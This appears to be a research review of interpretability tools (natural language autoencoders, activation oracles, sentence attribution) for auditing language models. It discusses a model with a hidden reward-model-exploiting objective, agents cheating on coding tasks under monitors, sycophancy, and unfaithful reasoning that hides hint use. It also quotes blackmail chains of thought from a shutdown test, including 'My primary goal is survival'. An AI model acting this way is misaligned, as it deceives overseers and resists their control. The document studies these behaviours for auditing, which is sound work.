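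NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up the model, the depth used in the test-awareness audit, often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. One plausible explanation is that the model represents its reason for the behaviour in the middle layers and the behaviour itself in later ones. In that case, an auditor reading the later layer would learn of the model's bias toward adding chocolate but not the reason for it. The earlier feature-based work also found no reward-model features in later layers, so a badly trained NLA is probably not the cause.

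The carrot couplet is more evidence that the layer matters. Besides steering with the edited "mouse" description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the line-break activation with one rebuilt from that description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme, this consistently made the line end in "mouse". The same replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6. The models differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that the Opus NLA is at the wrong layer for this plan.

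In both Haiku experiments, the researchers already knew which layer to use. An auditor of a new model would have to try several layers, and each NLA takes a lot of computing power to train. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### Auditing agents with and without NLAs

The researchers then tested whether NLAs would help an investigator that had not been told the objective. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the Haiku model and use various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents without access to training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

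One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features. It read the same layer as the NLA and was trained on the same kind of generic text, but it did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for exploiting reward models in general. So reading the right layer isn't enough if the method can't express the information in it.

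In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to produce a recipe with chocolate, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that starts the assistant's turn.

The NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under audit, so it already had information about the fictional paper in its weights, and the idea may have come from there rather than from the activation. A verbalizer trained on the later layer presumably had the same information in its weights but did not mention reward models, which is evidence against this. The activation seems to have contributed something, even if the verbalizer filled in details such as the study's name.

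The researchers also changed the grading rules from earlier work to let evidence from a model's internals count toward a win. This seems fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier audits. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. They also gave no benefit when agents could search the pretraining data alone, because a search for "reward model" quickly found the invented documents.

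### Reading several layers at once

Reading more layers would remove the need to guess the right one. If only one layer can be read, a middle-to-late layer is a reasonable default. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a model to describe activations from six layers of Qwen3-4B. The model learned to read all six and did best at layer 27 of 36. But the layer that works best on average can still be the wrong one for a particular question, as with the hidden objective.

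Bazzani and Mossing found further examples in "taboo" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer than one from layer 24. They then trained an NLA that takes activations from layers 8 through 35 at once. It was better than the single-layer NLA at finding these words, and did about as well or better on their other tests.

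This NLA still only has to reconstruct layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing point out that it might therefore leave out information from other layers that doesn't help with that reconstruction. To address this, they tried two versions that reconstruct several layers, but neither brought a clear benefit.

Other researchers have tried the same idea with activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A researcher can ask an oracle directly whether the other model suspects it is being tested. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation Oracles* that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added to a model, even when the input text didn't contain them.

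The original oracles read one layer at a time. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Luick trained versions that read three or six layers together and tested them on types of questions that were not in their training data. Accuracy rose by up to about 7 percentage points with three layers and 11 with six. The largest gains were in identifying the language of a text and telling whether a sentence refers to one person, where accuracy rose from about 60% to 80–90%. A model probably computes this information in its early layers, so the original oracle may have been reading too late a layer. Luick did not test whether an oracle trained on a single early layer would do as well.

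*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains on a broader benchmark, where chance is 0 and the original oracle scored 0.244. Reading at 62% of the model's depth instead of the middle added 0.025, and reading five adjacent layers added about 0.05. The paper's conference abstract is more negative, reporting that multi-layer oracles reached a lower training loss but did not improve substantially on later tests. Extra layers seem to help most when the information is clearest outside the usual layer. There is little evidence yet that they help with complex states such as an intention to deceive.

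### Activation oracles on safety tasks

The released oracles have more basic problems than the choice of layer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested them on Qwen3 models and found about half of their answers too vague to be useful. When asked what a model was uncertain about, an oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to most maths problems. Other answers were specific but wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, one oracle answered that the model was thinking about the number of eggs laid by two hens.

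Correct answers can be misleading too. Much of an oracle's training consists of identifying words near the activation, so it may reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. The oracle may also rely on its own knowledge. On topics censored in China, oracles that received no activations sometimes revealed more than oracles that received them.

The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which nearby text doesn't help:

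- **Predicting a number.** The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.
- **Detecting sycophancy.** The model changed its answer to match the user's preference and justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for detecting this was between about 0.55 and 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on the same data it had trained on.
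- **Noticing missing information.** The researchers compared runs in which a prompt included or left out a necessary fact, while keeping the words at the point of reading the same. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

Bauer and colleagues dispute part of the sycophancy result. They found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, even when their relative preference for "Yes" and "No" contains useful information. On a similar task, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 when calculated from this preference. Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC, so the default answer may not fully explain the difference, unless they calculated it from the final answers alone.

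Oracles did better at detecting a weak steering vector. When the researchers steered a model slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle's answers mentioned the sea before the model's text had noticeably changed. This might explain some earlier successes with fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can act like a constant steering vector.

Jakkli and colleagues think these problems can be fixed. They suggest training oracles on models' reasoning instead of ordinary web text, rewarding them for expressing uncertainty, and including more safety-relevant tasks such as sycophancy. They also suggest testing oracles on problems that sparse autoencoders are already known to solve. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future studies include, as standard, tasks that control for text inversion and a comparison with the same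 oracle when it receives no activations.

Bauer and colleagues tried some of these fixes. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. The new oracles were less vague and made fewer things up, but the researchers call the capability gains marginal. Oracles trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

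Their results also suggest that one token is often not enough. They asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, and graded the answers out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text. The oracle also made up less when it received more activations.

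NLAs seem to pass at least one check for text inversion. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) ran them on taboo models that had different secret words but were given identical prompts. The descriptions named a model's own word at 12–25% of the prompt tokens, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

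### Choosing tokens on a budget

The Claude NLAs produce about 500 tokens of text to describe one activation. Describing one activation at each of 50 tokens in a transcript therefore takes about 25,000 output tokens, and doing so for all 4,000 tokens of a long response would take 2 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor can apply the NLAs to only part of a long agent run.

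Torrielli and colleagues looked for a better way to choose that part. They ran NLAs for four open models on every token of transcripts from four datasets, and had a language model judge whether each of the 4.7 million descriptions mentioned the threat in question, such as a hidden instruction or a lie. They tried to predict the relevant tokens from signals such as the model's uncertainty, its attention, and the size of its activations. A simple classifier that used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it was in the user's message or the reply, usually did better than any of these signals.

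On three of the four datasets, reading the 5% of tokens this classifier selected found a relevant description at least 95.8% as often as reading all of them. Random selection did just as well on one of the three, where most descriptions were relevant, but reached only 76% and 59% on the other two. On the fourth dataset, Liars' Bench, which contains lies that the models themselves wrote, the classifier reached only 81%. Only 1–2% of the tokens there had relevant descriptions, and these were spread over the whole conversation.

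The Liars' Bench result is the most relevant to an auditor looking for deception. The classifier also had to learn from labelled transcripts with the same layout, and producing those labels requires running the NLA on many tokens. Half of the transcripts in each dataset were shorter than a few hundred tokens, so the results may not apply to long agent runs. If the auditor wants three relevant descriptions to guard against invented ones, the success rates drop to 79% and 57% on the two datasets where selection helped.

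Bowkis and Africa (2026), in *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, had a similar problem with evenly spaced tokens. They gave transcripts of agents that sometimes cheated on coding tasks to a monitor model, and used NLAs to read the monitor's activations at eight points. Most descriptions covered only the format of the nearby text, such as command-line output, and in one example they were almost identical for a cheating run and an honest one. Choosing tokens by the monitor's attention did not help.

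They got better results on two of their three groups of transcripts by asking the monitor whether the agent had cheated and reading the activation at its answer. This works well for a monitor, which has to judge the transcript, but is less suitable for finding out what an agent was thinking as it acted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it had not put together earlier, so a suspicion found at the answer may not have been present during the task.

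Averaging activations over a window of tokens also reduces the number of descriptions needed, since one description covers the whole window. This worked for the invented facts that Bazzani and Mossing studied, but not for taboo words, which appeared mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. Training an NLA on windows of up to 256 tokens reduced the loss for taboo words. An auditor looking for an unknown state won't know how many tokens it covers, so it makes sense to combine wide windows over the whole transcript with single-token readings at a few fixed places, including the start of each assistant turn.

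## A long maths solution, analysed sentence by sentence

A model that reasons in writing puts many of its intermediate results into the text, where anyone can read them without interpreting activations. Reading them doesn't show which ones mattered, so Bogdan and colleagues set out to measure that. They also argue against explaining one forward pass at a time. Suppose a model writes 70 sentences of working and then the answer "19". An explanation of the pass that produced "19" would probably show the model copying the number from a few lines earlier. To learn how the model got that number, a researcher would have to go back through a thousand or more earlier passes.

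The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved 25–75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, for 20 solutions averaging 144 sentences. They analysed each solution only up to the point where more than 98% of fresh continuations gave the same answer. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, planning 16%, and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, 14%.

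### From 20 bits to 19

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model begins with the shortcut, and by sentence 11 it has concluded that the number has 20 bits. In sentence 12 it writes that it should check this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666" and proposes converting to decimal and counting the bits from there. The model then works out

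$$6\cdot16^4 + 6\cdot16^3 + 6\cdot16^2 + 6\cdot16 + 6 = 419{,}430.$$

This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the model gets 19 bits in sentence 41. It points out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros may not count. It then wavers for several more sentences, and all fresh continuations reach the right answer only after sentence 73.

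To find which sentences made a correct answer more or less likely, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue the solution 100 times from each sentence. The share of correct answers fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. At that point the model had chosen a method that avoids the mistake, but had not calculated anything new or written the number 19.

The researchers also list five sentences that the model wrote in other runs in place of sentence 13. Two of them began a conversion of the whole number, and those runs ended in the right answer. The other three runs ended in a wrong answer, even though in one of them the model wrote the first digit as 0110 in binary, with the leading zero visible. The choice of method therefore seems to have mattered more than spotting the zero.

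That choice was partly chance, since the text before sentence 13 was the same in all these runs. The activations at sentence 12 may have only set a probability of writing a plan to convert to decimal, without containing a settled plan.

### Measuring importance by resampling

Bogdan and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for every sentence. For a sentence $S_i$, they keep the text before it and have the model write the rest of the solution 100 times, starting with a new sentence $T_i$. They compare the resulting answers, $A'_{S_i}$, with the answers from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence, $A_{S_i}$. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

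$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The importance score is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose 90% of the runs with a sentence answered 19 and 10% answered 20, but only 30% answered 19 when the model wrote something else instead. The sentence's importance would be about 1.03. The score doesn't show the direction of the change, so a sentence that makes a solution go wrong can rank as high as one that corrects it.

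The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes runs in which the model replaces a sentence with a paraphrase of it, since these provide little evidence about whether the idea mattered. The researchers convert both sentences to vectors with a small language model and keep only the runs in which the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8, the median in their data.

This filter may leave few runs, because calculations tend to come back in much the same form. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten runs are unreliable. Similarity between vectors is also a crude test of meaning. "It's 19 bits" and "It's 20 bits" would probably count as the same sentence, although solving the problem means deciding between them.

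The same runs can show how one sentence affects a later one, $S_f$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_f) = P(S_f \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_f \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}).$$

A sentence counts as appearing if the new text contains a close enough match. In one incorrect solution, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It got 187 − 98 = 89, but the correct answer is 90. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. Stating the difference of 89 raised the probability of six later sentences, which expressed doubt or checked the work, by 0.16 to 0.28. Near the end, the model wrote that it would check the hundreds place for 4s again, and this raised the probability of the final-answer sentence by 0.41. The hundreds count was already correct, so this check strongly influenced what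 followed without finding the error.

### Why forced answers favour calculations

Earlier studies often measured importance by interrupting the model and making it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues also did this after each sentence. They added the start of a final answer, had the model complete it 100 times, and measured how much the sentence changed the answers. Calculations mattered most by this measure, but under resampling, planning and expressions of uncertainty scored highest, and calculations and recalled facts scored lower. A second model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, showed a similar pattern under resampling.

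The results differ because only resampling lets the model keep reasoning. After sentence 13, the model has a method but no result. If it has to answer immediately, it can't carry out the conversion, and its accuracy is zero. Forced answers can improve only once the calculations are in the text, so this method attributes the improvement to the calculations. Under resampling, the model can go on to carry out its plan, so the change appears at the sentence that introduces the plan. By the time the model reaches 6 × 65,536, almost any replacement sentence would do the same multiplication, so replacing that sentence has little effect. The answer still depends on the multiplication, but the plan had already made that step very likely.

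Forced answers are more informative when the model could reasonably answer at any point. In a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied these methods to invented criminal cases, where all the evidence is in the prompt and the model must choose between guilty and innocent. They inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence and compared the model's scores for the two words. In one drug case, a sentence about the large quantity and the paraphernalia moved the model strongly towards guilty, and the next, about the defendant's innocent explanation for the items, moved it back to neutral. In some cases, the verdict the model favoured changed partway through. Forced answers therefore show which conclusion the text supports so far, while resampling shows where the eventual outcome became likely.

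### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. They identify these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest.

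The same heads tended to be receiver heads across problems (the correlation between two halves of the problem set was 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to attend to the same sentences (an average correlation of 0.60), but randomly chosen heads agreed nearly as well (0.45). Receiver heads attended most to sentences of planning, uncertainty and self-checking, and very little to calculations.

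To test whether these heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the most concentrated heads, and to 37% when they mostly chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, accuracy was 49% and 53%, a difference well within the margin of error. Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model can evidently do without many of them.

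A third method measures the direct effect of one sentence on another. Resampling can't isolate this effect, because replacing a sentence may change a later one only through the sentences in between. The researchers kept the text unchanged but blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and every head. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the tokens in each later sentence.

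In the hexadecimal problem, blocking attention linked sentence 12, the decision to check the first answer, to sentence 43, which gives the conflicting result of 19 bits. Sentence 43 in turn affected sentence 65, the question of why the results differ, and sentence 12 affected the explanation in sentence 66. Bogdan and colleagues call this a tentative circuit in the chain of thought. Its nodes are whole sentences, so it doesn't show how the model detected the conflict. Blocking attention also creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, which may distort the results.

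### Weak agreement between the methods

The three methods agree only slightly more than chance would predict. The average rank correlation was 0.22 between resampling and receiver-head attention, 0.20 between resampling and attention suppression, and 0.19 between suppression and receiver-head attention. The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions and the second in 19, so the agreement is probably real. But a rank correlation of 0.2 means that two rankings share only about 4% of their variance.

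Bogdan and colleagues consider this correlation substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and the resampling scores contain random noise. The correlation between suppression and resampling also rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where most influence should be direct. The methods agree on planning and backtracking sentences as broad categories, and on parts of the hexadecimal example, but two methods would often give a researcher different top sentences. In conference slides on this work, Macar and colleagues say that methods with and without access to the model's internals converge on the same sentences, which is too strong a claim for individual sentences.

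Self-checking sentences are an example of the disagreement. They receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have fairly low counterfactual importance. Perhaps later sentences often refer back to a check even though the check rarely changes the answer. Position also affects the attention scores, because later sentences have more competitors for attention but are closer to the text that follows them.

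The legal project found a weak relationship too. The correlation between the attention a sentence received and its importance under resampling was 0.23, and JeaniceK and colleagues found very little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on different measures. The correlations in the original study were about 0.2, so the two sets of results may hardly differ, although JeaniceK and colleagues describe the original correlations as high. They also judged the overlap by eye and used an 8-billion-parameter model for one measure and a 70-billion-parameter model for another. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that the methods disagree.

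The project's clearer finding is that the important sentences were mostly recalled facts, not plans or expressions of uncertainty. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that reaching a verdict requires weighing many facts, whereas a maths problem depends on choosing the right sequence of steps. The kind of sentence that matters most seems to depend on the task.

### Ideas that come back after removal

A model may leave out a sentence at one point and write the same thing three sentences later. Resampling would then show a small effect even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues address this with a measure they call resilience. They have the model rewrite its reasoning from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they have the model rewrite the text again from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds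 its content survives.

They then calculate importance using only the runs in which no similar sentence appears at any later point:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

They applied this to a version of Anthropic's blackmail test, in which the model faces shutdown. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. All types of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure, but sentences that plan the blackmail stood out under the new one. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, about the same as shifting a 50% chance by two to four percentage points.

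The method may account for part of the contrast. A run that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting such runs almost guarantees a large effect for planning sentences. Statements about survival aren't tied to the outcome in this way, so their low score is more informative. But the emails in the prompt still describe the coming shutdown, so a model could be acting to protect itself without writing that it is. Macar and colleagues accept that the model's internal representations may differ from its text, and they don't treat the result as definitive.

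Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes a replacement sentence. At influential points in the reasoning, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by people, or taken from other models or other runs, barely changed how often the models used blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that exact point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The researchers think a model tends to ignore or correct text it would not have written itself.

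The pattern was less clear in maths, where the model ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of its own. This may be because a mathematical correction depends less on context than a change of strategy does. Still, the blackmail results are a reason to be cautious about any method that deletes or hides sentences, because the model then has to continue from reasoning it would not have produced.

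### Attribution over units the user chooses

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a cheaper method, AttriCoT, that works with units of any size. The user decides how to divide the prompt, the chain of thought and the final answer. AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records how likely the model still finds each later unit. It then fits a linear model for each unit $y_t$ of the output:

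$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t) \approx \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{1}[x_s] + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{1}[y_\tau] + \gamma_t.$$

The left side is the average log probability of the unit's tokens. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if a unit of the prompt ($x_s$) or of the earlier output ($y_\tau$) is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. In the default version, which removes one unit at a time, the fit is exact, and each score is the drop in log probability when that unit is missing.

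AttriCoT takes about one forward pass per unit and generates no new text, so a solution of 144 sentences would need a few hundred passes at most, compared with over 14,000 continuations for resampling. But it shows only which earlier text made a given sentence likely, not whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route.

Wei and colleagues tested four models on five sets of problems, removing the units that each method ranked highest and measuring how much less likely the target text became. AttriCoT did better than their version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. On simple maths problems, its advantage over the stronger variant of that method was 3–19%. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because AttriCoT ranks units by nearly the same quantity that the test measures, while the masking method uses changes in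 the whole distribution over possible tokens.

Removing one unit at a time also underestimates the importance of anything the model has written twice. In the hexadecimal solution, the model calculates 419,430, later recalculates it, and then uses it to confirm the answer. Deleting either calculation leaves the other in place, so both would probably get low scores. A linear model can't represent that either calculation is enough on its own. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations are limited. A version of AttriCoT that also removed random pairs of units performed only slightly better.

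For their own tests, they split the chains of thought at blank lines and merged neighbouring pieces when there were more than 100. They chose blank lines because reasoning models insert them naturally. They didn't test whether splitting by sentence would have given different results.

### Graphs built from many chains

All these scores describe particular solutions, and a sentence that was decisive in one may never appear in the next. To find recurring patterns, researchers must compare many chains of thought for the same prompt. Macar and colleagues did this for a model that decided whether to interview job candidates. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 chains of thought, then generated one continuation from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and measured how much each cluster changed the share of positive decisions.

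Sentences restating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model more likely to answer yes, by up to 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. Counting which sentences go with which decision would have ranked this sentence near the top.

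Grouping similar sentences also lets us draw many solutions as one graph, in which each node is a recurring step and each solution is a path. These graphs are messy, but they can predict to some extent how a partly written solution will end. A coarser graph uses strategies as nodes instead of steps. For the hexadecimal problem, it has two main nodes, one for multiplying the number of digits by four and correcting for the leading zero, and one for converting to decimal. In many solutions, the model switches back and forth between the two strategies to check its work, so the change of method at sentence 13 appears to be common and not peculiar to one run.

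*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses a larger unit called a sub-thought, a complete, self-contained passage that contains an answer. Each node in its graphs is a distinct answer that the model proposes along the way. For the hexadecimal solution, such a graph would show the model's answer changing between 20 and 19, but not that a single sentence had made the change likely.

### Is the sentence a natural unit?

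Some evidence suggests that sentences correspond to something in the model. Receiver heads concentrate on particular sentences across long distances. Bogdan and colleagues also trained a classifier on activations averaged over each sentence, and it identified the sentence's function fairly well (an F1 score of 0.71 across eight categories). But they didn't compare sentences with other ways of dividing the text. The heads might be responding to a few tokens within those sentences, and the classifier may partly rely on typical words such as "Wait".

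Sentence boundaries are often arbitrary. In the hexadecimal solution, "Hmm, let's see" counts as one sentence, and so does a line that works out three powers of 16. The résumé analysis includes the fragment "He has a B.", presumably because the software mistook the full stop in a degree title for the end of a sentence. Splitting the text more finely than by sentence has made little difference to how well the graphs predict outcomes, which suggests that the exact boundaries matter little for that purpose and that the sentence is mainly a convenient choice.

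The right size of unit probably depends on how concentrated the cause is. One sentence was enough to explain the change from 20 to 19. In Macar and colleagues' experiments with hints, the influence built up gradually over the whole chain of thought, with no single sentence responsible. They describe the chain of thought as hierarchical, which would mean that sentences, groups of sentences and strategies can all be valid units for different questions.

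Sentences are a good unit for plans that the model writes down and might not have followed. A deception that the model was bound to carry out would be harder to find by scoring sentences. If nearly every continuation ended in the same lie, replacing any one sentence would leave the outcome unchanged, and every sentence would score close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by choosing maths problems that the model solved only some of the time, but an auditor can't choose how consistently a model deceives.

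## Answers steered by hints, and what the written reasoning admits

Scoring the sentences of a chain of thought can't reveal the influence of something the model never wrote down. To study such influences, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached that answer, and researchers call it unfaithful.

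### How often models admit to using a hint

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point. It tested models with six types of hint on questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and the harder GPQA, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

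Models without reasoning training seem to describe a cue's influence less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the 10,276 runs in which a written hint had changed the answer, and found that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. It also depended on the hint:

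| Hint | What the prompt claims about the wrong answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question list it as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

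The models' written reasoning mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore be more likely to notice a model using a stolen answer than one deferring to an expert.

These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge more lenient, and the model possibly a later version. A second scoring method, which accepted any mention of the hint, raised the rate for sycophancy from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds could pass the second test and fail the first. Young also ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have switched by chance.

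Which text the auditor can read also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers.

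For the newest closed models, the evidence comes mostly from their developers, because outsiders can't see the raw reasoning they would need to repeat these tests. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. The companies measure faithfulness differently, and none publishes a full set of tests. A full set would need more than hint tests, which detect reasoning that justifies an answer the model already had, but not text that gives the model more steps of computation without describing them, or text that contains a hidden code.

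### Many small nudges

An unmentioned hint might cause one badly flawed step, which a careful reader could find, or it might slightly bias many steps. A low acknowledgement rate doesn't show which. Macar and colleagues tested this with the same 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues had used for maths. They gave it MMLU questions with and without a professor's supposed opinion, 100 times each, and chose 40 on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

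They then cut each chain off after its first sentence, its second, and so on. They placed each fragment under the same question without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole chain, rather than jumping at one sentence as it would if that sentence carried the effect. Without the hint, the model didn't immediately correct the biased reasoning, so the individual steps must have seemed reasonable.

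The hint seems to affect the model's ordinary choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often comes before the model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often in hinted runs. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They see it as a genuine but biased process, and note that hints don't change the answer more than 80% of the time.

Some of the rise was inevitable, because a model given more of a chain that ends in a particular answer is more likely to give that answer, whether or not a hint produced the chain. Comparing these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much the hint contributed. The curve's gradual shape is more informative than the rise itself, because it is evidence against a single decisive step.

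A similar pattern appeared in the résumé experiment, which used Qwen3-8B. The researchers changed only the applicant's name, to suggest either a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions, but the name changed how often certain kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The estimate comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than an intervention.

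There may therefore be no single incriminating sentence. Each sentence could seem unbiased when read alone, and the bias would show only when the researcher compares many runs with and without the suspected influence. An attribution graph for one token would have a similar problem, since it would explain only one of the many choices the hint affected.

A single activation might still be enough to detect that a hint had an effect, as it was for the linear probe in Denamganaï's experiment. The combined effect of many small influences may therefore be detectable in one activation even though no single step produced it. But such a probe needs labelled examples of the influence, and it wouldn't show how the influence worked.

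### Writing on after the answer is settled

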